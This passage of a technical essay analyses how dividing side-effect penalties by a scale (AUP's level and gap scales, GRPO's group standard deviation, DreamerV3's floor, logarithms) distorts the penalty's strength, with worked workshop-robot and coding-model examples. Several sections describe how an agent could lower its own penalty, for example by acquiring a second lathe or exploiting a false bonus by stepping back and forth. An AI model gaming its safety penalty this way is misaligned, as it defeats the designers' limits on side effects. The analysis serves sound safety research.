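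The result is different if the action has a real effect on later value. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the workshop robot gives up 0.9 in reward for a tool that raises the value of the next state by 1. Getting the tool is exactly as good as doing nothing, so the estimated gap is pure noise, while the numerator is about 1. An estimated gap of 1.16σ gives a fraction of about 8.6 if σ is 0.1 and about 86 if σ is 0.01. The penalty therefore becomes effectively ten times as strong as the robot's estimates improve, although neither the tool nor the workshop has changed.

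The maximum causes a well-known problem in Q-learning itself. Each update moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Turner and colleagues' algorithm uses this rule for every auxiliary reward as well as for the penalized one. Because the maximum tends to select entries that are too high, the agent overestimates the next state, then carries part of that error back to the present one. If every state has five equally good actions and every update leaves fresh noise of size σ, the overestimate b in each Q-value settles where

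b = γ(b + 1.16σ), or b = 1.16γσ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is about 10.5σ. It cancels in the raw penalty because it affects the action and the no-op equally, but it stays in a level scale. The noise that makes a gap scale erratic can therefore also make a level scale too lenient. In the workshop, σ = 0.5 would raise the average estimated scale from 10 to about 15.2. The penalty for damaging the lathe would then be about 2/15.2 = 0.13 instead of 0.2, and at λ = 1 the robot would take the shortcut, which is worth 0.15.

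Double Q-learning, the usual remedy for the overestimate, keeps two tables. It chooses the best action with one and reads that action's value from the other. A gap scale computed this way can again have the wrong sign. Suppose five actions, including the no-op, are equally good and the two tables have independent errors. The first table selects the no-op a fifth of the time, which makes the gap zero. The rest of the time, the second table is equally likely to rate the chosen action above or below the no-op. The gap therefore averages zero but is negative 40% of the time.

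### The accuracy that the convergence proof requires

Turner and colleagues proved that an AUP agent's learned values converge if the scale converges and is strictly positive in every state. They also assumed the usual conditions for Q-learning, which are that the agent explores indefinitely and its updates shrink at a suitable rate.

The proof has three steps:

- With n auxiliary rewards, if every auxiliary Q-value is within x/(2n) of its limit, the raw penalty is within x of its own. The 2 appears because each difference contains two Q-values.
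- If the raw penalty and the scale are both close enough to their limits, so is the penalized reward.
- If the penalized reward is close enough to its limit, so are the values that the agent learns from it.

The second step contains the division. Let C be the smallest limiting scale in any state, B the largest sum of scale and raw penalty, and ε the error that the designer will tolerate in the penalized reward. The proof requires both estimates to be within

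εC² / (λB + εC)

of their limits. The table gives the result for λ = 0.67, B = 100 and ε = 0.1, and the accuracy this implies for each Q-value with thirty auxiliary rewards.

| Smallest scale C | Accuracy of penalty and scale | Accuracy of each auxiliary Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.000025 |
| 0.1 | 0.000015 | 0.00000025 |

Reducing the smallest scale tenfold makes the accuracy requirement about a hundred times stricter, because the slope of P/D with respect to D is −P/D². The third step makes the requirement stricter still. To bring the learned values within 0.1 of their limits, the penalized reward has to be accurate to within 0.1 × (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.0002 at γ = 0.996. For C = 1, the penalty and scale would then have to be accurate to about 0.000003.

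Meeting these figures guarantees convergence, but an agent may converge without meeting them. The proof combines the largest B in any state with the smallest C in any state, and the agent may never visit either state. A level scale can satisfy the bound easily. If C is 3,750, the scale is the same everywhere, and no penalty exceeds it, then B is at most 7,500 and the bound allows an error of 260. A gap scale requires more accuracy, though less than the table suggests, because the penalty often shrinks with the gap. On the route to a goal worth 1 at γ = 0.996, the gap and the increase from one step are each about 0.004, so B is about 0.008 and the required accuracy is about 0.0003.

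Wherever doing nothing is optimal, the gap is zero. C and the allowed error are then also zero, so the proof no longer applies. This happens whenever an agent has finished its work or should wait for a person to get out of the way. Turner's rule covers the case of exactly zero, but it doesn't make the fraction converge as the estimates approach zero. In the example with five equally good actions, the penalty for the highest-rated action keeps switching between 0 and λ/γ, however small the noise becomes, because fresh noise changes which action has the highest entry.

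The gridworld experiments in *Conservative Agency* were an easy test of these problems. They used the level scale and a learning rate of 1, so each new estimate replaced the old one. That learning rate doesn't meet the proof's condition on update sizes, but it works well when the same action in the same state always has the same result. An agent in a noisier world, or one that used a neural network instead of a table, would have larger errors in the denominator.

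### Spikes, freezing and misplaced learning

In training, a near-zero scale would first show up as spikes in the penalty. If the gap is 0.01 with errors of 0.01, as in the earlier example, and an action raises the value of the next state by 0.01, the correct penalty at λ = 0.67 is 0.67. An agent that estimates the gap afresh for each update computes a penalty of 100 or more about once in 600 updates.

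The effect of one spike can last a long time. With a learning rate of 0.1, a penalty of 100 lowers the action's estimated value by about 10. If the action is really worth 1 more than doing nothing, the agent needs 22 ordinary updates before it rates the action higher again. Because it now avoids the action, it makes those updates only when it explores. In the last third of training, Turner and colleagues' agent chose at random among five actions 20% of the time, so it would try any one avoided action on about 4% of its visits to a state. Recovery would take around 550 visits to that state, and if training ended first, the agent would never choose the action again.

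The no-op doesn't have this problem, because its raw penalty is zero whatever the errors and stays zero when divided by any non-zero scale. Repeated spikes therefore push an agent towards doing nothing. This inaction looks like the effect of too large a λ, so a designer might lower λ, which would weaken the penalty in states where the scale was accurate.

A false bonus, by contrast, attracts the agent back to the action, so the agent quickly collects new estimates and can correct a random error. But a neural network's error in a given state can persist over many visits. Suppose the network keeps estimating a negative gap in one state, which turns the penalty into a bonus of 4λ. Equation 5 excludes decreases in value, so the agent could step towards its goal from that state, step back without a penalty, and repeat. At γ = 0.996, a bonus of 4λ on every second step adds up to a discounted return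 of about 500λ, or 335 at λ = 0.67, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

With a neural network, a spike in one state also harms learning in others. When a network learns by reducing squared error, the size of each adjustment is proportional to the error, so a spike that produces an error of 100 changes the parameters a hundred times as much as an error of 1. The largest spikes can come from states where the agent's choice matters least, because the gap is smallest there. All states share the same parameters, so those adjustments also change the agent's behavior in states where its choice matters much more. Setting a minimum for the scale or a maximum for the penalty would limit the spikes.

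## Normalizing by the spread of rewards in language-model training

Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning often divide by the spread of the rewards the model has just earned, which is a simpler scale than any in AUP. The model answers a prompt, and a checking program or a second model scores the answer, for instance 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The answer's advantage is its score minus the expected score. Training makes the answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change.

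Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the mean reward μ of that group serves as the expectation. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation σ, so answer i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Group normalization subtracts μ from each reward and divides the result by σ. Both numbers come from answers the model has just written. If a designer includes a side-effect penalty in the reward, σ therefore acts as the scale D(s), and the model's behavior changes the penalty's effective strength, λ/σ.

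The model has less opportunity to exploit this than an AUP agent has. An AUP agent can incur a penalty once to enter a state with a large scale, and then cause side effects there with little further penalty. GRPO computes a new σ for each group of answers, and the training code treats σ as a constant when it computes the update, as *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. Training therefore doesn't directly reward an answer for widening the spread, although the effective penalty for a violation still changes whenever the model's typical behavior does.

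### Sixteen answers and one penalty

Suppose a coding model sometimes deletes files outside the folder it has to edit, and the designer subtracts λ from the reward of every answer that does so. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt.

If all 16 answers delete files, every reward and the mean μ fall by λ. Each reward's difference from the mean stays the same, so the penalty contributes nothing to the update, whether λ is 1 or 100. Subtracting μ causes this, so dropping the division by σ would not help. A model that deletes files in 95% of its answers does so in all 16 answers to a prompt 44% of the time, and this rises to 85% for a model that deletes files in 99% of its answers.

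Now suppose one answer deletes files, and the designer normalizes the penalty separately from the primary reward. The penalty is −λ for one answer and 0 for the rest, so its mean is −λ/16 and the offending answer lies 15λ/16 below that. The standard deviation is λ√15/16. Dividing gives an advantage of −√15, or about −3.9, because λ cancels. A penalty of 1 and a penalty of 100 have the same effect. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with 15 in place of 16 in the denominator, which gives −3.75.)

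Once λ drops out, the number of violations in the group determines the effective penalty for a violation. This penalty is the gap between the advantages of answers with and without a violation, because training can only move probability between the two.

| Answers that delete files | Advantage of each | Advantage of the others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | −3.87 | 0.26 | 4.13 |
| 4 of 16 | −1.73 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
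| 8 of 16 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 of 16 | −0.26 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | – | – |

A model that breaks the rule half the time thus faces less than half the price per violation of one that rarely breaks it.

In the third case, the designer adds a penalty to the primary reward before normalizing. Suppose half of the answers are correct and earn 1, the other half earn 0, and none deletes files. The standard deviation is 0.5, so a correct answer's advantage is 2 higher than a wrong one's. If one answer deletes files and incurs a penalty of 100, the standard deviation rises to about 24, and the difference between correct and wrong falls to 0.04. The model learns almost nothing about the task from that group. The penalized answer's advantage is still about −3.9, and raising λ further would weaken the task signal without strengthening the signal against deleting files.

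Within that group, a deletion still outweighs a correct answer by 100 to 1, as the designer intended, but this ratio doesn't hold across groups, which all update the same parameters. After normalization, a correct answer is worth 2 in an evenly split group without a deletion, while avoiding the deletion is worth about 4 in the group that has one. A deletion therefore counts in training about as much as two correct answers to other prompts, instead of the 100 the designer chose.

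Normalization can also make a tiny penalty large. If all 16 answers earn the same primary reward and one of them deletes files, only the penalty makes their rewards differ, and the answer that deletes files gets a normalized reward of −3.9 even if λ is 0.01.

### When dividing changes the objective

Multiplying the whole update by a positive number changes the step's length but not its direction, so training still optimizes the same objective. Dividing every prompt's contribution by one standard deviation, computed over the whole batch, has only this effect. Dividing each prompt's contribution by its own σ weights some prompts more than others, which can change the step's direction.

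Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this a question-level difficulty bias. When the model gets nearly all of its answers to a question right, or nearly all wrong, σ is small and the question gets extra weight. They derived the update that maximizes expected reward and found that it includes a baseline but not σ, so their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), doesn't divide by σ. It also omits GRPO's division by the length of each answer, which had weakened the penalty per word for long wrong answers.

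To test it, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics questions with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and evaluated it on five benchmarks. Dr. GRPO kept the model's accuracy and made its wrong answers much shorter. This result is evidence about the length term, but the experiment removed both divisions together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing σ.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the bias exactly for rewards of 0 and 1. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, training without the division maximizes the average of p. With the division and large groups, it maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, a result that they credit to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of that curve is

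1/√(p(1 − p))

which is the weight that training gives to a small improvement in p. It is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

This weighting can reverse whether a change to the model counts as an improvement. Suppose a change would raise the success rate on one prompt from 90% to 91% and lower it on another from 50% to 48.5%. The average success rate falls, so the change counts as a loss when training on p. GRPO weights the gain by 3.3 and the loss by 2, which makes them 3.3 and 3 points, so the change counts as an improvement. This conflict can't arise with a single prompt and a single reward, because arcsin √p rises whenever p does.

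To see how much the weights matter in practice, Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems that another model had attempted 64 times each. In the large-group limit, dividing by σ raises the share of the training signal that comes from very hard and very easy problems (solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time) from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because small groups on these problems are often unanimous (all right or all wrong) and contribute nothing. About 44% of the problems would give a unanimous group of eight, and 32% a unanimous group of 16.

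The extra weight helped in that simulation. The quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start ended with an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of this gap may be due to slower learning without the division, since with 0-or-1 rewards the undivided update is at most half as large as the divided one.

The same mathematics applies to a separately normalized penalty, with the rate of violations in place of p. In groups of 16, the weight on each percentage point of violations is about 1.9 when the model breaks the rule half the time and 3.7 when it breaks it 1% of the time. As violations become rarer, the weight approaches √15, the same value as in the worked example. Training therefore pushes harder, per percentage point, against rare violations than against common ones. Many designers would welcome this difference, but it doesn't come from their choice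 of λ.

Only the first of the three effects for a group of 16 leaves the objective unchanged. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean gives the same update as an unbiased method, apart from a constant factor (15/16 for groups of 16). Groups in which every answer violates the rule contribute nothing, but mixed groups make up for them on average. Mixed groups can still be hard to find. If only one answer in 1,000 complies, 98% of groups contain no compliant answer. The second and third effects change the objective because they replace the designer's weighting of the penalty against the primary reward with one that depends on how often the model violates the rule.

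Even dividing the rewards in a batch by a single scale can change the objective if another term is not divided. GRPO usually subtracts a separate term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. When the spread of rewards falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a given difference in reward counts five times as much relative to that term. The relative strength of a side-effect penalty added outside the normalized reward would change in the same way.

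### A separate scale for each reward

Designers increasingly train on several rewards at once, such as correctness, format and length, and usually add them up before normalizing. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this discards information. Suppose a prompt has two answers, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward, its advantage is −0.71 and the other answer's is 0.71, whether the other answer earns one reward or both.

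Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group, adds up the results, then normalizes again over the whole batch. An answer that earns both rewards now has twice the advantage of one that earns a single reward. As the worked example showed, normalizing a reward cancels any multiplier inside it, so GDPO applies the designer's weights after the first normalization.

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which models call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. The figures are averages of five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

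| Training method | Average accuracy | Answers in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the summed reward | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| The same, without dividing by σ | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format, perhaps because format differences had too little influence on training. When a group's answers differ only in format, dividing by σ turns that small difference into a full-sized advantage. Without the division, a format difference is worth at most 1, while correctness differences on other prompts are worth up to 6. The division had partly put the two rewards on a common scale, although nobody had designed it for that.

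Adjusting GDPO's reward weights was also a poor way to control the model's behavior. In a mathematics experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and the model kept earning it despite the lower weights. Changing the reward itself worked better. When short answers earned the length reward only if they were also correct, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

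GDPO's final normalization introduces another scale that changes with the model. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives its effect for a single reward. If rewards differ within M of the B groups in a batch, the normalization multiplies the advantages by √(B/M). If the penalty for deleting files were the only reward and one group in 16 contained a deletion, the advantage of the only response in that group that deleted files would go from −3.9 to −15.5. The factor is the same for every group in the batch, so it changes the size of the update but not its direction.

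Separate normalization can also let a rare success cancel the penalty for a rare violation. Suppose only one of 16 answers solves a hard problem, and it is also the only one that deletes files. Its advantage is 3.9 for correctness and −3.9 for the penalty. With equal weights, the total is zero for this answer and for each of the other 15. The model learns nothing from the group, even if the designer set the raw penalty at 100 times the reward for a correct answer.

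Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, call this kind of compensation "constraint neglect". They replace the average of the normalized rewards with a soft minimum, which gives most weight to an answer's lowest rewards. They trained models of three sizes on medical questions, with a judge marking the answers against 5 to 17 criteria, and tested them on the HealthBench benchmark with five runs each. The best checkpoints from each run averaged 0.178, 0.192 and 0.207 with GDPO, from the smallest model to the largest. They averaged 0.179, 0.213 and 0.232 with GRPO on a weighted sum of the criteria, and 0.180, 0.214 and 0.254 with the soft minimum.

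GDPO's advantage over ordinary GRPO did not carry over to this task. One likely reason is that every criterion was a yes-or-no judgment, so GDPO had fewer mismatched units to correct. Another is that Montero and colleagues multiplied each criterion by its priority before normalizing. GDPO cancels these multipliers, so it treated minor and major criteria alike, while GRPO on the weighted sum kept the priorities.

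### Constraints and mismatched spreads

In constrained training, the designer sets a limit on how often the model may break each rule, and the training program raises or lowers each rule's multiplier λ to meet that limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, studied what group normalization does to these multipliers. If the program adds up the reward and the penalties before normalizing, a constraint's standardized score ends up with the multiplier

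λσ_C / σ_S

where σ_C is the spread of that constraint's violations and σ_S is the spread of the sum. Suppose the primary reward and one constraint both have a multiplier of 0.5, and half of the answers earn the reward. If one answer in 16 breaks the rule, the constraint's spread is 0.24 against 0.5 for the reward, so its standardized score has about half the weight. If eight answers break it, the two weights are equal. Raising the multiplier of any one constraint usually also raises σ_S, which then reduces the weight of everything else in the sum.

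Girgis and colleagues recommend normalizing each component separately and then applying the multipliers. They first tested this in a gridworld where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. When they summed the components before normalizing, violations fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the learned multipliers were small. When they normalized each component separately, the agent used the 1% allowance and its results varied less between runs.

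They also ran the gridworld with fixed weights. When they summed the rewards before normalizing, the smallest lava weight they tried, 0.01, already reduced visits to lava almost to the minimum, and larger weights added little. When they normalized each reward separately, changing the weight changed the number of visits gradually. One would expect the result at 0.01 from groups in which all attempts reach the goal or all fail, because the lava penalty is then the main source of spread and its size hardly matters.

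In a driving benchmark, the distortion went the other way. When the rewards were summed before normalization, compliance with the rule about staying on the drivable area still fell short of its target, even though the rule's multiplier was close to the maximum. Normalizing separately raised compliance in the first stage of the test from 88.7% to 92.8% and the overall score from 0.743 to 0.774, but progress along the route was slower (0.796 instead of 0.868).

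A third experiment used grade-school mathematics problems. The primary reward was for short answers, and correctness was one of the constraints. The table gives the share of correct answers for three model sizes. PPO-Lagrangian is an older constrained method that uses a critic.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, summed first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
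| Constrained GRPO, normalized separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

GDPO also normalizes separately, but at 7 billion parameters it scored almost 12 points lower than the constrained version, so separate normalization alone can't explain the gain. Separate normalization worked in combination with multipliers that kept rising until the model met its target.

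Which method distorts the trade-off depends on the units the designer has in mind. Within one group, summing before normalizing preserves the exchange rate between raw reward and raw violations, while normalizing separately replaces it with an exchange rate between standard deviations. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original objective. This matters less to them than to a designer with a fixed λ, because a multiplier that responds to the measured violation rate can correct for whatever units it has.

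### The case for normalizing

Engineers usually normalize to keep the size of the updates steady. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and very small ones make updates vanish. Without normalization, the lone answer with a penalty of 100 would have an advantage of about −94, while the correct and wrong answers to an ordinary prompt would have advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. No single learning rate would suit both prompts. With normalization, the average squared advantage in any mixed group is 1, whatever the reward's units, so an engineer can keep the same learning rate when the reward changes. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales each reward by its variance so that engineers don't have to tune the rewards' relative sizes by hand.

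Ge and colleagues give a theoretical argument for dividing by a separate σ for each prompt. When the rewards on a prompt vary less, the objective for that prompt curves less, so an optimizer can safely take longer steps, and dividing by σ lengthens them. When the average σ is below 0.4, as it often is for a mixture of easy and hard questions, they prove a better bound on the speed of learning than for updates without the division. In their experiments, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly in the middle of training, but the difference at 7 billion parameters was within the noise.

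Their proof assumes that different prompts don't interfere with each other and that each prompt's gradient is known exactly. Real training estimates the gradient from a few answers, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by σ amplifies the error. For a given amount of noise in the rewards, the minimum squared error of the estimate is proportional to 1/σ², so it is more than four times as large for a group with one success in 16 as for an evenly split group. The prompts that get the longest steps therefore have the least reliable directions, much as small gaps made AUP's penalty least reliable.

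### Dropping the division or moving it

With a single correctness reward, how, or whether, to divide by the spread of rewards seems to matter little. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, compared dividing by the group's spread, dividing by the spread of a small batch, and not dividing, and found no significant difference in performance or in the growth of answer length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found much the same in a similar comparison. Both adopted the batch version, which avoids favoring prompts by difficulty.

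Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation or the batch's matters more when training includes a penalty. *DLER* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit on answer length. Answers became shorter with either divisor, but accuracy on AIME fell over time with the group's and stayed stable with the batch's. *TRiMS* (2026) also found that strict length limits left many groups with only one or two successes, whose advantages became so large that training was unstable. It fixed this by dividing by the batch's standard deviation while still subtracting the group's mean.

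Subtracting the mean can also cause problems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers groups in which 15 of 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of only 0.26, and a length penalty of 0.1 on one of them lowers its advantage to −0.13, so training discourages a correct answer for being somewhat long. In an evenly split group, the same penalty would leave the answer's advantage at 0.82. Dropping σ would shrink the −0.13 but not change its sign. The paper instead chooses the penalty so that a correct answer of average length never has a negative advantage.

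*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) describes a version that subtracts the mean of the whole batch as well. If all 16 answers to a prompt delete files, each of them then gets a negative advantage, provided that answers to other prompts mostly comply. The update moves probability towards answers that the model didn't generate, some of which may comply. Subtracting the batch mean doesn't change the average update apart from its scale, and it adds noise, since every answer to a prompt that is merely hard also gets a negative advantage.

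Computing σ over the whole batch restores the designer's exchange rate across prompts, but one large penalty then affects every prompt. If the coding model deletes files in 1% of its answers at a penalty of 100, the standard deviation of the batch is about 10. The normalized difference between a correct and a wrong answer is then about 0.1 on every prompt, compared with 2 in groups split evenly between correct and wrong answers with no deletions. Once the model stops deleting files, the task signal becomes about 20 times as strong, although neither the task nor the learning rate has changed.

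## Safer ways to set the scale

The level, gap and reference-action scales and the spread of a group's rewards all change with the agent's behavior. A designer can avoid this by not dividing at all, or by dividing by a number the agent can't influence. Other options are to limit how far the scale can change, cap side effects instead of penalizing them, or rank safety above the task.

### Leaving out the scale

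In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues subtracted λP(s,a) without dividing it by anything that varied with the state. They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a large grid. The agent earned its reward by creating or removing cells of certain colors. A hidden score measured how much the agent disturbed the green patterns, which its reward ignored. Disturbing one pattern typically added 4 to the score.

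Training had three stages. Turner and colleagues first had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and used its observations to train a network that compresses each view of the grid into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned the auxiliary Q-values. They then froze this Q-network and trained the agent on the penalized reward for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. The agent's actions in this last stage could not change the Q-network or the schedule for λ.

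They also tried higher final values of λ on the easiest of their four tasks.

| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

With λ at its default of 0.1, the agent earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward with just over half of that agent's side effects. Results like these led Turner to say that AUP didn't need normalization. But raising λ fivefold cut the agent's reward by more than half, so the useful range was narrow. Under a level scale, an agent that increased its attainable utility fivefold would change the penalty's effective strength by the same factor.

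Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on only the easiest task, then used them on the other three. On those tasks, the penalized agent's side effects were about 75%, 63% and 39% of the unpenalized agent's, so one bare multiplier was useful throughout the game. But when they used eight auxiliary rewards instead of one, with the same λ, the agent's reward fell from 30.9 to 0.2, even though the penalty is an average over the auxiliary rewards. This surprised Turner and colleagues, and they did not explain it.

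In the workshop, a λ of 0.1 with no scale gives the robot a penalty of 0.2 for damaging a lathe in either room. The shortcut adds only 0.15 to its reward, so the robot goes around. Enlarging its abilities doesn't lower the penalty, but the penalty still depends on the units in which the designer records lathe speed. Under the rising schedule, the shortcut is worth taking until λ passes 0.075, so the robot would keep hitting the lathe for the first three quarters of the last stage, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real workshop.

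### Measuring the scale once

Dividing the penalty by a scale that is measured before training and never updated removes the units without letting the agent influence the scale. The best quantity to measure is the raw penalty of a mild action, because it is a difference of Q-values and so doesn't change when a constant is added to them. In the room with one lathe, the one-step power dip has a raw penalty of 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 in both rooms gives a scaled penalty of 4 for damaging a lathe in either one. With λ = 0.05, the weighted penalty is 0.2 in both. If the designer switches to percentages and measures the scale again, the result is the same.

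A single starting state may be unusual, so the designer could instead average the mild action's penalty over the states that a frozen reference policy visits. If that policy is an early, cautious version of the robot that spends half its time in each room, the average is 0.75. Later training can't change this average because the reference policy no longer learns.

Measuring in advance also makes noise easier to handle. The designer can average thousands of estimates, and any remaining error multiplies every penalty by the same factor. If the mild action has almost no effect, the designer sees a number close to zero before the agent starts work and can choose a different action.

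A frozen scale becomes out of date as the environment changes. Suppose that whenever the robot recharges, every lathe on the circuit slows by 1% for one step. With one lathe, the raw penalty is 0.01 and the scaled penalty is 0.001. If the owner expands the workshop to a hundred lathes, the raw penalty rises to 1 and the scaled penalty to 0.1, which may be enough to stop the robot from recharging. A live reference-action scale would also have grown a hundredfold, keeping the scaled penalty at 0.001. This is why Turner's 2018 design measured the ImpactUnit again at every step.

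Remeasuring the scale at intervals is a compromise, but an agent that can predict the next measurement gains by enlarging the scale beforehand. Starting every measurement in the same room stops the robot from affecting the result by walking down the corridor, though it can still do so by accepting a second lathe for that room. A designer could therefore remeasure only after people have changed the workshop, and exclude anything the robot has acquired.

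Some penalties have a fixed scale. Relative reachability, for example, averages the agent's loss of access over all possible states. *Low impact agency* places this penalty in the same family as AUP, with a different weight on each change in value. AUP's weight is one over the total attainable utility after a no-op, whereas relative reachability's is one over the number of states, which no action can alter. Access to each state is a number between 0 and 1, so there are no arbitrary units either. This still doesn't guarantee that one λ suits every environment, and Krakovna and colleagues chose λ separately for each.

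### Setting a floor

A designer who wants to keep a live scale can stop it from getting too small by dividing by max(D(s), d₀), where the floor d₀ is a fixed positive number. The effective strength then never exceeds λ/d₀. With a floor of 1 and λ = 1, the workshop robot's penalty for brushing the lathe when D is 0.1 is 0.02 instead of 0.2. A floor also prevents false bonuses, because it replaces a negative estimate of the gap with d₀.

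Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, put a floor on the scale used in DreamerV3, an agent that learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3 earns a small fixed bonus for varying its actions, which makes it explore. The bonus has less influence when the task's returns (its discounted totals of reward) are larger. To keep that influence steady, the algorithm divides returns by max(1, S), which never falls below 1. S is a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch.

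When rewards are rare, almost all returns are close to zero, and the differences between them are mostly errors in the agent's predictions. Dividing by a small S would amplify those errors until they outweighed the exploration bonus, so the floor prevents this division when S is below 1. Hafner and colleagues note that dividing by a standard deviation can fail when rewards are sparse, because the standard deviation is then near zero.

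The percentiles are instead meant to keep a few extreme returns from stretching the scale. In the previous section's example, a penalty of 100 on 1% of a coding model's answers raised the batch's standard deviation to about 10. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would exclude those answers. But if the model deleted files in 10% of its answers, the range would jump to about 100.

The design is still in use. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) changed how the agent learns its model of the world but kept this normalization. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), instead learns only from the sign of each advantage, so it has little need of a scale. This would work badly for a side-effect penalty, because once a penalty is large enough to make an action's advantage negative, increasing it has no further effect on that action.

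DreamerV3 divides the whole return by S, so a penalty inside the return would keep its exchange rate with the task reward. An AUP designer who borrows the floor divides only the penalty, and then three problems remain:

- **The price can still fall.** In the room with two lathes the level scale is 20, so a floor of 1 has no effect and the robot still takes the shortcut.
- **The floor has units.** A floor of 1 means one thing when lathe speed is a fraction and another when it is a percentage. A designer can avoid this by setting d₀ to a fixed share of a scale measured once.
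- **Small but genuine gaps lose their penalty.** On the way to a distant goal worth 1, the gap and the gain from one step are each about 0.004 at γ = 0.996. The gap scale gives each step a penalty of about λ, but with a floor of 0.1 it is 0.04λ. The floor therefore undoes the gap scale's advantage for delayed effects.

Adding a ceiling d₁ limits the first problem. If the scale can move only between 5 and 10, the robot's actions can change the penalty for the same damage by at most a factor of two. In the second room, the scale is then 10, the penalty for damage is 0.2, and the robot goes round. As the designer moves the floor and ceiling closer together, the scale approaches a fixed number and has the same risk of becoming out of date.

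### Taking logarithms

A penalty on differences of logarithms removes the level scale's dependence on how many steps a change takes:

P(s,a) = Σᵢ | ln Qᵢ*(s,a) − ln Qᵢ*(s,∅) |

If doing nothing leaves the agent's abilities as they are, a 1,024-fold gain or loss always incurs a total penalty of 6.9λ. The formula also handles units better than a single scale for all the rewards, because each auxiliary reward can have its own units. Multiplying any one of them by c adds ln c to both of its terms, and the two additions cancel.

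An added constant doesn't cancel in a difference of logarithms. Damaging the only lathe incurs a penalty of ln(10/8) = 0.22, but if the designer adds 1 to the auxiliary reward at every step, the penalty falls to ln(20/18) = 0.11. It also falls to 0.11 in the room with two lathes, where at λ = 1 the robot again takes the shortcut. For small changes, the difference of logarithms approximately equals the change divided by the level, so it also penalizes the same loss less when the agent has more to lose.

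Using logarithms strengthens the incentive to enlarge the scale. Under a level scale, accepting the second lathe added a penalty of λ and reduced later penalties by 0.1λ a step, which wasn't worthwhile at γ = 0.9. With logarithms, accepting it adds a penalty of only λ ln 2, or about 0.69λ, and reduces later penalties by about 0.12λ a step. The discounted reduction is 1.06λ, so the robot now gains by accepting the lathe just to lower the penalty for later damage.

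Losing all ability incurs an infinite penalty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In AUP's gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every attainable utility to zero, so the agent would never finish. DreamerV3's networks predict a related quantity called symlog, which is ln(x + 1) for positive x and −ln(1 − x) for negative x. With symlog, losing the lathe's whole value of 10 incurs a penalty of 2.4 instead of an infinite one. But adding 1 makes the penalty depend on units again, so the same loss incurs 6.9 when speed is expressed as a percentage.

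Other researchers have applied curves to the values themselves instead of taking differences of logarithms. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, gave agents in four gridworlds one objective for the task and another for safety. Each agent transformed its Q-values for the two objectives, then added them up. The most successful transform was

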